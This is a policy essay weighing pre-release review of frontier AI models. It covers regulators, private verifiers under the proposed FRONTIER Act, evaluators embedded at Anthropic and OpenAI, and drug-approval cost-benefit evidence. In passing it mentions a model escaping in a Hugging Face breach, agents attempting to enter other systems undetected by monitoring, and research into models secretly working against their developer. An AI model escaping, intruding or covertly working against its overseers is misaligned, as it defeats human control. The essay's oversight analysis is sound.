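China publishes the pass marks, risk categories and minimum number of questions for its tests, while companies keep their question banks private. The White House has published none of these details for its own framework. Individual decisions in China are much harder to examine than the tests. The public can see which services completed filing, but the 2023 rules don't require officials to publish test results or explain refusals, and they require reviewers to protect state and commercial secrets. In 2024, an employee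 of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first review for unclear reasons and had to guess what to change.

The EU publishes its legal requirements in full, and its law lists the grounds on which the AI Office can act. Outsiders still see little of the evidence, because developers send their documents to the office through a confidential system.

Both systems also focus on what reaches the market. China's 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a model that stays inside a company needs no filing. The EU requires developers of the largest models to notify the Commission during development, but it doesn't require approval before staff use those models.

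The Hugging Face breach has made it a practical question whether the EU's AI Act covers models still in testing. An EU official said the Commission would not apply the Act during testing but would apply it once a model escaped and affected the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, so companies may challenge the Commission's reading in court. Even if the Commission is right, it could act only after a model had escaped.

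## Who should carry out the review?

A government agency, a licensed private verifier or the platform that distributes a product could review AI models before release. The table compares these three as reviewers of frontier models in late 2026.

| | Government agency | Independent verifier | Platform, such as an app store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on weapons and classified threats, short of AI specialists | Strong, but in a few small groups | Strong on malware and fraud |
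| Access | Whatever the law compels | Whatever the law or a contract with the developer allows | The finished app, usually not the model |
| Independence | No product to sell, but open to political pressure | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Often sells a competing product |
| Funding | Taxes or company fees | Developers or donors | Commissions and developer fees |
| Answerable to | Courts and the legislature | Whoever licenses or hires it | Mostly its own management |

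The platform is the weakest of the three candidates and is more useful for enforcing someone else's decision, so the choice is between the agency and the verifier.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers and a private profession would have to start from scratch. The government already has classified intelligence and experts on biological and nuclear weapons, but it lacks access to the models, up-to-date testing methods and the people who know how to use them, many of whom work for the developers.

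Khan was analyzing a law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The law would require CAISI to test each frontier model before release, but CAISI couldn't block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, as under the American AI Security Act.

### How much testing an agency can afford

CAISI is tiny compared with the FDA's drug center. The staff numbers here are approximate.

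| Body | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | Probably a few dozen |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| FDA drug center | More than $2 billion, mostly from company fees | Roughly 5,000 |

An AI agency wouldn't need to be as large as the FDA, which also oversees thousands of drugs already on sale. If five developers each released four frontier models a year, CAISI's whole budget would come to $500,000 per model, and the British institute's to about $4 million. Charging developers the FDA's fee for a new drug application, about $4.6 million, for each of the 20 models would raise about $92 million a year.

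Private evaluators are attracting more money than CAISI. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating models, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The two companies' combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, or 40 times CAISI's budget.

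But private evaluators are short of people too. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI and spent six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

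### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed combining public authority with private expertise. The government would decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules, but could choose which one. The regulators would therefore compete for clients, while the government would check their results and could take away their licences.

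Suppose a government wants medical chatbots to make fewer than one serious error in 10,000 answers. One private regulator might test each chatbot every month on old patient records. Another might require a live feed of conversations and check it for mistakes with software. If the second regulator's clients keep exceeding the limit, that regulator loses its licence and its clients have to find another one.

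Private regulators could pay the salaries that AI specialists expect, and they could change their methods without waiting for a new law. Competition would also give them a reason to invent cheaper tests, but they might compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes, which is feasible for harms such as wrong medical answers. But if a type of catastrophe has never happened, a lenient regulator and a strict one would have the same record on it until it did.

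### Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create a version of this market. Under the July text from the US House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organizations". Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing developers' safety measures. Verifiers could use different methods if the Under Secretary approved their plans.

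A developer would need a verifier if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures were good enough, including for models that only its staff use. Smaller frontier developers would need only an annual audit of whether they had followed their own safety plans. A developer with a weak plan could pass that audit by following the plan.

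The developer would choose the verifier and presumably pay it. The bill forbids companies from tying an auditor's pay to the result of the audit, but it has no such rule for verifiers. It leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations.

A verifier would report at least every six months. Suppose it finds that a company's monitoring misses many of its agents' attempts to enter other systems:

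| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The verifier sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| Day 14 | The company tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the problem |
| Day 21 | The verifier states whether that is enough |
| Day 30 | The company sends the government its response and the verifier's opinion, and publishes the report with permitted redactions |

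Sending the report to both at once is a good rule because the company can't soften it first. But the bill sets no specific penalty for a company that meets every deadline but fixes too little. Regulations could require some corrections. Otherwise the government could force a change only if the problem posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The verifier would have to refer such a case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and defying the secretary's emergency order could cost the company up to $10 million a day.

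A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company didn't carry out. This would encourage verifiers to report problems, though a nervous one might list every conceivable weakness to protect itself.

In *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Lori Trahan, Andrew Freedman of Fathom praises the idea of competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". That accountability would come almost entirely from the licence, because the bill makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

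Illinois has gone further than Congress with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The July text of the FRONTIER Act limits state rules on outside audits, so it could override that requirement. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supports the FRONTIER Act but wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready.

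### How a certifier missed the wrong silicone

Europe has relied on private certifiers for medical devices since the 1990s, and the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, shows how they can fail. To sell its implants, PIP needed an accredited body to approve its design documents and quality controls, and it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. The documents described medical-grade silicone, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants.

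TÜV Rheinland inspected the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice. It announced every visit, never examined PIP's business records and never ordered a test of the implants. PIP's staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. French officials found the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

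The certifier checked what the company chose to show it, on days when the company was ready, and the rules allowed this. The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to investigate if they saw signs of a problem. The EU now requires surprise audits at least once every five years.

An AI developer could mislead a verifier in much the same way, by providing a safer version of a model than the one its staff use or by handing over only flattering records. To guard against this, the verifier would need to take its own samples from live systems without warning. The FRONTIER Act would give it access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, which is broad enough to allow surprise checks, but the Act doesn't specifically require them. Patients could sue TÜV Rheinland, and a Paris appeal court found in 2021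 that it had been negligent, but under the FRONTIER Act negligence would not be enough to hold a verifier liable.

#### Who chooses and pays the verifier

A verifier that depends on its clients for fees may have little reason to be strict. Suppose it has three clients that each pay $20 million a year, and it finds a serious weakness at one of them. If reporting it carries a 30% chance of losing that client, the expected cost is $6 million a year. If it stays silent, there might be a 2% chance each year that the weakness causes a visible disaster and the verifier loses its licence, along with all $60 million in fees. The expected cost of silence is $1.2 million a year.

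If the government repeated enough of the verifier's tests to have a 25% chance of catching the omission, the expected cost of silence would rise to at least $15 million. The FRONTIER Act allows this, because the Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, suggests that such changes work. It describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The risk from a frontier model is much harder to remeasure than pollution, but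 random assignment and a common fund would also reduce a developer's influence over its verifier.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work in their offices in late 2026, before any federal law required it and before the White House accord's December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial freedom in September. But two people told Reuters that, as late as October 5, the companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

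On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

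The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, although Anthropic may share architectural details it considers important enough. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team must also keep its work from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Other evaluators have less freedom, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

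This access is valuable because a company's public account can leave out important details. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the evaluator METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but accepts that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners and the law gives them access, while METR's access depends on a contract.

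OpenAI's terms are tighter. On November 16 it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models for safety problems. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give many of the details.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; it can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
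| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Sam Altman promised "employee-like" access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable, though it hopes for more in 2027. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.

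Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

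Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

OpenAI has good reason to be cautious. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for hackers, and METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes nobody reached sensitive information. Strict security rules can deal with that risk without letting the company choose which employees an evaluator may question.

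The best reviewer would probably be an agency that uses private verifiers but doesn't let developers choose them. It could charge developers a fee, assign each developer a verifier and give that verifier a legal right of access to records, staff and live systems. The agency would make the final decision itself, so that a company could challenge it in court. It would also need enough experts to repeat some of the tests and recognize a poor report, and CAISI could hardly afford that many on its present budget.

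## What would review before release cost, and what would it prevent?

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful or useless product (a Type I error) or by rejecting a good one (a Type II error). Delaying a good product is a milder form of Type II error. With the same evidence, a stricter standard makes Type I errors less common and Type II errors more common.

Officials usually get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. Patients hurt by an approved drug can testify and sue, while people who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it would have saved them. In the 1970s Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, said the agency couldn't find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. Hearings that criticized approvals were too frequent to count, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*.

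### What happened after the 1962 drug law

From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year in the United States. From 1963 to 1970, after Congress began to require proof of effectiveness, the average was 16.1. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) attributed the whole fall to the law. Using data from before the law, mainly on the size of the drug market, he predicted that companies would otherwise have introduced about 41 new drugs a year.

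Peltzman found little evidence that the missing drugs were useless. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, he reasoned, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience, but they hardly did. He estimated that patients saved roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $350 million to $450 million through fewer new drugs, less information and weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

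Peltzman thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the law, but one of his own comparisons suggests that the FDA did better. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, but only 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. He discounted the difference because the money wasted on such drugs had hardly changed as a share of the value of new drugs.

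The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before the law and that the number of important new drugs had stayed stable. Peltzman's model allowed for the earlier decline, and he considered the FDA's list of important drugs subjective. A better criticism is that new drugs also became rarer in other countries, and that companies may have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Gieringer (1985) makes both points in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, although he opposes mandatory approval. The law probably caused some of the decline, but Peltzman's figure is likely too high.

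His paper also leaves out drug safety. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the older law. His results bear most directly on proposals to make AI companies prove that their products work, such as the AI Now Institute's. They are less relevant to a review limited to dangerous abilities.

Many of the researchers on this side have links to institutions that favor free markets. A University of Chicago policy center paid for Peltzman's work, and Gieringer published in the Cato Institute's journal. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), a sympathetic update, received funding from a Chicago program on choice and competition in health care. The FDA, meanwhile, was defending its own record. This is a reason to look closely at the assumptions behind the estimates, though it doesn't make the estimates wrong.

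### Counting deaths from delay

Gieringer tried to measure the harm from slow drug approval in lives rather than dollars. He estimated how much new drugs had reduced deaths from high blood pressure, strokes, infections and other diseases between 1950 and 1977, then assumed that a delay in approval postpones all of those gains. If reviews took 8 to 19 months, the delay would lead to between 21,000 and 120,000 additional deaths per decade.

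The range is wide because he relied on "best guess" estimates from death statistics and conversations with medical experts. He acknowledged that the assumption about delay may exaggerate the number of lives lost. Doctors underused drugs for high blood pressure for many years after approval, so approving them a year earlier might not have saved a full year's worth of lives.

His clearest case is timolol, a heart drug known as a beta blocker. The FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks seven months after a trial showed that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. On those figures, about 4,000 to 5,800 people died during the wait. However, doctors could already prescribe a similar drug that wasn't officially approved for that use.

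Gieringer listed three major drug disasters abroad in the 1960s, each of which might have caused up to 10,000 deaths or serious injuries in the United States. He doubted that testing before sale would have detected the danger in at least one case, an asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 patients who used it too often.

Comparisons with other countries can also mislead. When senators asked Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Americans lacked, he mentioned practolol, another beta blocker on sale in Britain. Gieringer's list of drug casualties includes about 1,000 claims involving practolol in Britain between 1969 and 1975.

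In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues studied the 1992 law that let the FDA charge fees and hire more reviewers. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved but later withdrawn caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years.

A single drug, the painkiller Vioxx, may be enough to reverse that result. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in The Lancet in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 40% of the people in the lower estimate died and each lost only ten years of life, the total loss would be about 350,000 years. A slower review might not have caught the problem, so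 the fees can't fairly be blamed for all of that loss. But when a few products cause so much of the harm, one more case can completely change an average over many ordinary approvals, and the same would be true of AI models.

### A standard of proof for each disease

A common standard for drug trials gives a drug with no effect a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the passing threshold that would do patients the least total harm.

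"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" compares the harm from a disease with the harm from a drug's side effects. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, while rejecting a good one leaves their disease untreated. The usual standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval. The paper calculates that this is too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the best threshold is about ten times higher, at 23.9% to 27.8%, because patients with advanced disease have little to lose from a drug that fails. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best threshold is 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard is too lenient.

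The calculation depends on strong simplifications. In an earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) assumed that half of the drugs entering a trial work and that side effects are equally bad for every disease. At least one of them disclosed a financial relationship that might be relevant. But the basic conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, since the best standard has to change with how much harm each mistake does.

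FDA guidance now covers trials that use Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The first approach the guidance gives for designing such a trial still ties it to the conventional Type I error rate, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

By the same reasoning, the standard for releasing an AI model should depend on the harm it could do. Where the possible harm is a biological weapon, a strict standard is worthwhile even if it means refusing some safe models.

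### When extra testing pays

Medical devices offer a more direct test of how much review is worthwhile, because Europe long required less evidence than the United States. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) studied the period from 2004 to 2013 for coronary stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open. Both systems checked safety, but the FDA also required proof of effectiveness.

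| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to doctors, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Arrival of stents sold in both markets | First | 10 months later |
| Share with a published clinical trial | 20% of those sold only in Europe | 85% |
| Average number of patients in a published trial | 280 | 1,313 |

European doctors had more stents to choose from but knew less about them. They gradually used a stent more while it was in American trials, apparently because they were learning from the results. Grennan and Town estimated that American requirements were close to the best level, and that Europe would gain from making its trials at least 16 months longer. They also found that Europe benefited from American testing without paying for it. University grants funded the work, and both economists declared no relevant financial interests.

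Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* (2025) found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for certain established types of device, companies invented more, especially smaller and less experienced ones, and severe injuries did not increase. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* notes that after the FDA moved devices out of its strictest class, the number of new devices rose by 2.3 a year, from a base of only 0.5, and calls the injury results mixed and somewhat noisy. In slides for a talk, Rogers describes the case for review before sale as compelling for radical, high-risk technologies and less clear for established ones.

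For AI, the same pattern would justify full reviews of models with new abilities, but not of small updates to familiar chatbots.

### A worked example for AI

In an invented example, developers submit 1,000 models, 20 of which have a dangerous flaw. A test catches 80% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, and the agency blocks every model the test flags.

| | Blocked | Released | Total |
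|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound models | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Review lowers the share of released models with the flaw from 2% to about 0.45%. But 86% of the models it blocks are sound, because sound models are much more common than flawed ones.

To judge whether this is worthwhile, suppose that the review delays every model at a cost of 1 unit each, and that blocking a sound model costs another 10 units. The delays cost 1,000 units and the wrongful blocks cost 980. The review prevents 16 flawed releases, so it pays if each would have done more than this much harm:

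(1,000 × 1 + 98 × 10) / 16 ≈ 124 units

If one unit is $10 million, the review is worth its cost when an average flawed release would cause more than about $1.24 billion in damage. This threshold changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to one assumption | Harm per flawed release above which review pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 124 units |
| 100 of the 1,000 models are flawed | 24 |
| Only 2 are flawed | 1,249 |
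| The test catches 40% of flawed models | 248 |
| It wrongly flags 2% of sound models | 75 |
| It wrongly flags 30% | 246 |
| Delay costs 5 units per model | 374 |
| A wrongful block costs 100 units | 675 |
| Half of the harm happens anyway, through a model available elsewhere | 248 |

The number of flawed models has the largest effect in this table, so choosing which models to review may matter more than improving the test. If a quick screening selected 200 models, including 18 of the 20 flawed ones, and only those 200 were reviewed, the break-even point would fall to about 27 units, ignoring the cost of the screening.

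Retesting flagged models also helps. Suppose the agency retested all 114, at 1 unit each, and blocked only those that failed again. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent, the agency would block about 13 flawed models and 10 sound ones, and the break-even point would be about 95 units. Letting companies appeal can therefore improve the overall result as well as being fairer to them. The gain would be smaller if both tests tended to make the same mistakes.

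For a rare catastrophe, the harm in this calculation is the size of the disaster multiplied by its probability. If a disaster would do 100,000 units of harm, the original review is worthwhile if a flawed release has more than about a 1 in 800 chance of causing one. Nobody can measure that chance, but an agency would only have to judge whether it is above 1 in 800. That is easier than estimating it exactly, though experts could still disagree.

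The example makes review look better than it is by leaving out models that companies never build because they expect review to be expensive, which was Peltzman's main concern about drugs. It also leaves out the flaws that companies would find and fix before submitting a model, which makes review look worse than it is.

### Would review favor large companies?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an opinion article responding to Kevin Hassett's comments in May 2026, argues that large firms can pay for lawyers and survive delays, while start-ups and university laboratories can't. Small firms gained most when the FDA relaxed its rules for medical devices, which supports this argument. A $5 million review would add 5% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but double the cost of one that took $5 million.

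Review can also protect established companies from cheaper rivals. In 2015 the median wait for approval of a generic drug, a copy of a brand-name drug whose patent protection has ended, was 42 months. Mulligan cites an FDA finding that generics sold for only 6% less than the brand-name drug when there was one on the market, but 48% less when there were two. Slow approval of a second generic can therefore keep prices high for years.

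The best answer is to exempt models that are unlikely to be dangerous and to charge small developers lower fees. Few start-ups would have to go through a full review, because few can afford to train a frontier model.

The companies and organizations in this debate have their own interests. OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed laws for government testing, and they could afford the testing more easily than most competitors. Private evaluators would gain clients. Daniel Castro, an opponent, works at the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank whose listed supporters have included Google, Microsoft and other technology companies.

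### Who would control the reviewer?

The AI Now Institute, which wants more oversight, warns that an FDA-style system could turn into "check-box certification" and give companies an opportunity for regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. An AI agency would be especially vulnerable to capture because many of the experts it needs have worked for the developers or may want to.

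Reviewers can also be too strict. The FDA approved no new drugs for heart and circulatory conditions between 1968 and 1972. Seidman learned from FDA staff that this was largely because one official who could block them thought there were already enough. Managers removed the bottleneck once they were convinced that American patients were missing out. An AI agency could reduce both dangers by having several people share each decision, publishing its reasons and reporting how long each review took.

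Political punishment is harder to prevent. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro points to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. If the government could have held up all of Anthropic's releases, it would have had much more power over the company in that dispute. Londoño thinks the danger is especially great for products that help people express themselves, because an administration may dislike what they produce.

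The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that officials can already stop a model without a licensing law. Even Londoño accepts that a process set by Congress would at least require public reasons and a chance to appeal. The law could also let a company go to court as soon as the agency missed a deadline, so that officials couldn't punish the company by ignoring its application.

### China and the need for defensive tools

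Castro argues that American companies would bear the burden of review while foreign competitors kept releasing models. He notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, but companies develop AI models in months. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that many models come and go within 10 to 15 months.

The strength of this objection depends on how long the review takes. If a rival's product makes a model obsolete after 12 months, a 30-day review takes up about 8% of the model's useful life, and a ten-month review takes up more than 80%. A short review would be unlikely to end the United States' lead, since the best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to pass the same review, and Chinese companies already go through one for public chatbots at home. However,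 an American rule would not slow a Chinese company selling in other countries.

A delay can also leave people without tools to defend themselves. The same abilities that help criminals break into a computer system help its owner find the weaknesses first. Castro thinks the underlying problem is badly secured software, and he wants the government to improve security and give CAISI more money for voluntary testing.

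Giving defenders early access would avoid much of this harm. Anthropic released Mythos Preview that way, the June executive order provides for trusted partners, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls such access reasonable. Deciding who qualifies is difficult. A large bank is an obvious choice, but a rural hospital with one computer technician may need the help more and is less likely to be chosen. An agency could let security companies use the model on behalf of such organizations and widen access in stages while the review continued.

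### Is review a prior restraint on speech?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* suggests that a review like the FDA's would be unconstitutional. American courts presume that the First Amendment's protection of free speech is violated by prior restraints, which are government orders that stop people from saying or publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards if it breaks the law. Castro considers AI models closer to software and publishing than to drugs, and notes that American law normally deals with fraud or defamation after publication.

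Courts have never fully settled the similar question of whether the US government can require a licence to export encryption source code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide. A model's weights are harder to describe as speech, because people can't read them the way programmers read source code. A developer could reply that it chose how the model answers, and that users have a right to receive those answers.

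The free speech objection is strongest when a review covers the opinions a model expresses. If an American agency tested what a chatbot said about history or the government, as Chinese reviewers do, courts would almost certainly strike down the rule. A test of whether an agent can break into a power company's network would be easier to defend, because it concerns what the model does. Many dangerous abilities fall between these two cases. For example, instructions for growing a virus are both information and a means of causing harm.

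If courts did treat a model's release as speech, they might look to *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that approved films. The Court allowed review in advance only if the censor carried the burden of proof and, within a short, fixed time, either let the film be shown or went to court for a prompt decision.

Those conditions conflict with drug approval, in which a company must prove its case and can't sell while it waits. A law like the proposed MONITOR Act would be more vulnerable under *Freedman* than one that gave the government a month to test a model and then required it to persuade a judge. The second kind of law could let a judge extend the deadline if testers needed more time.
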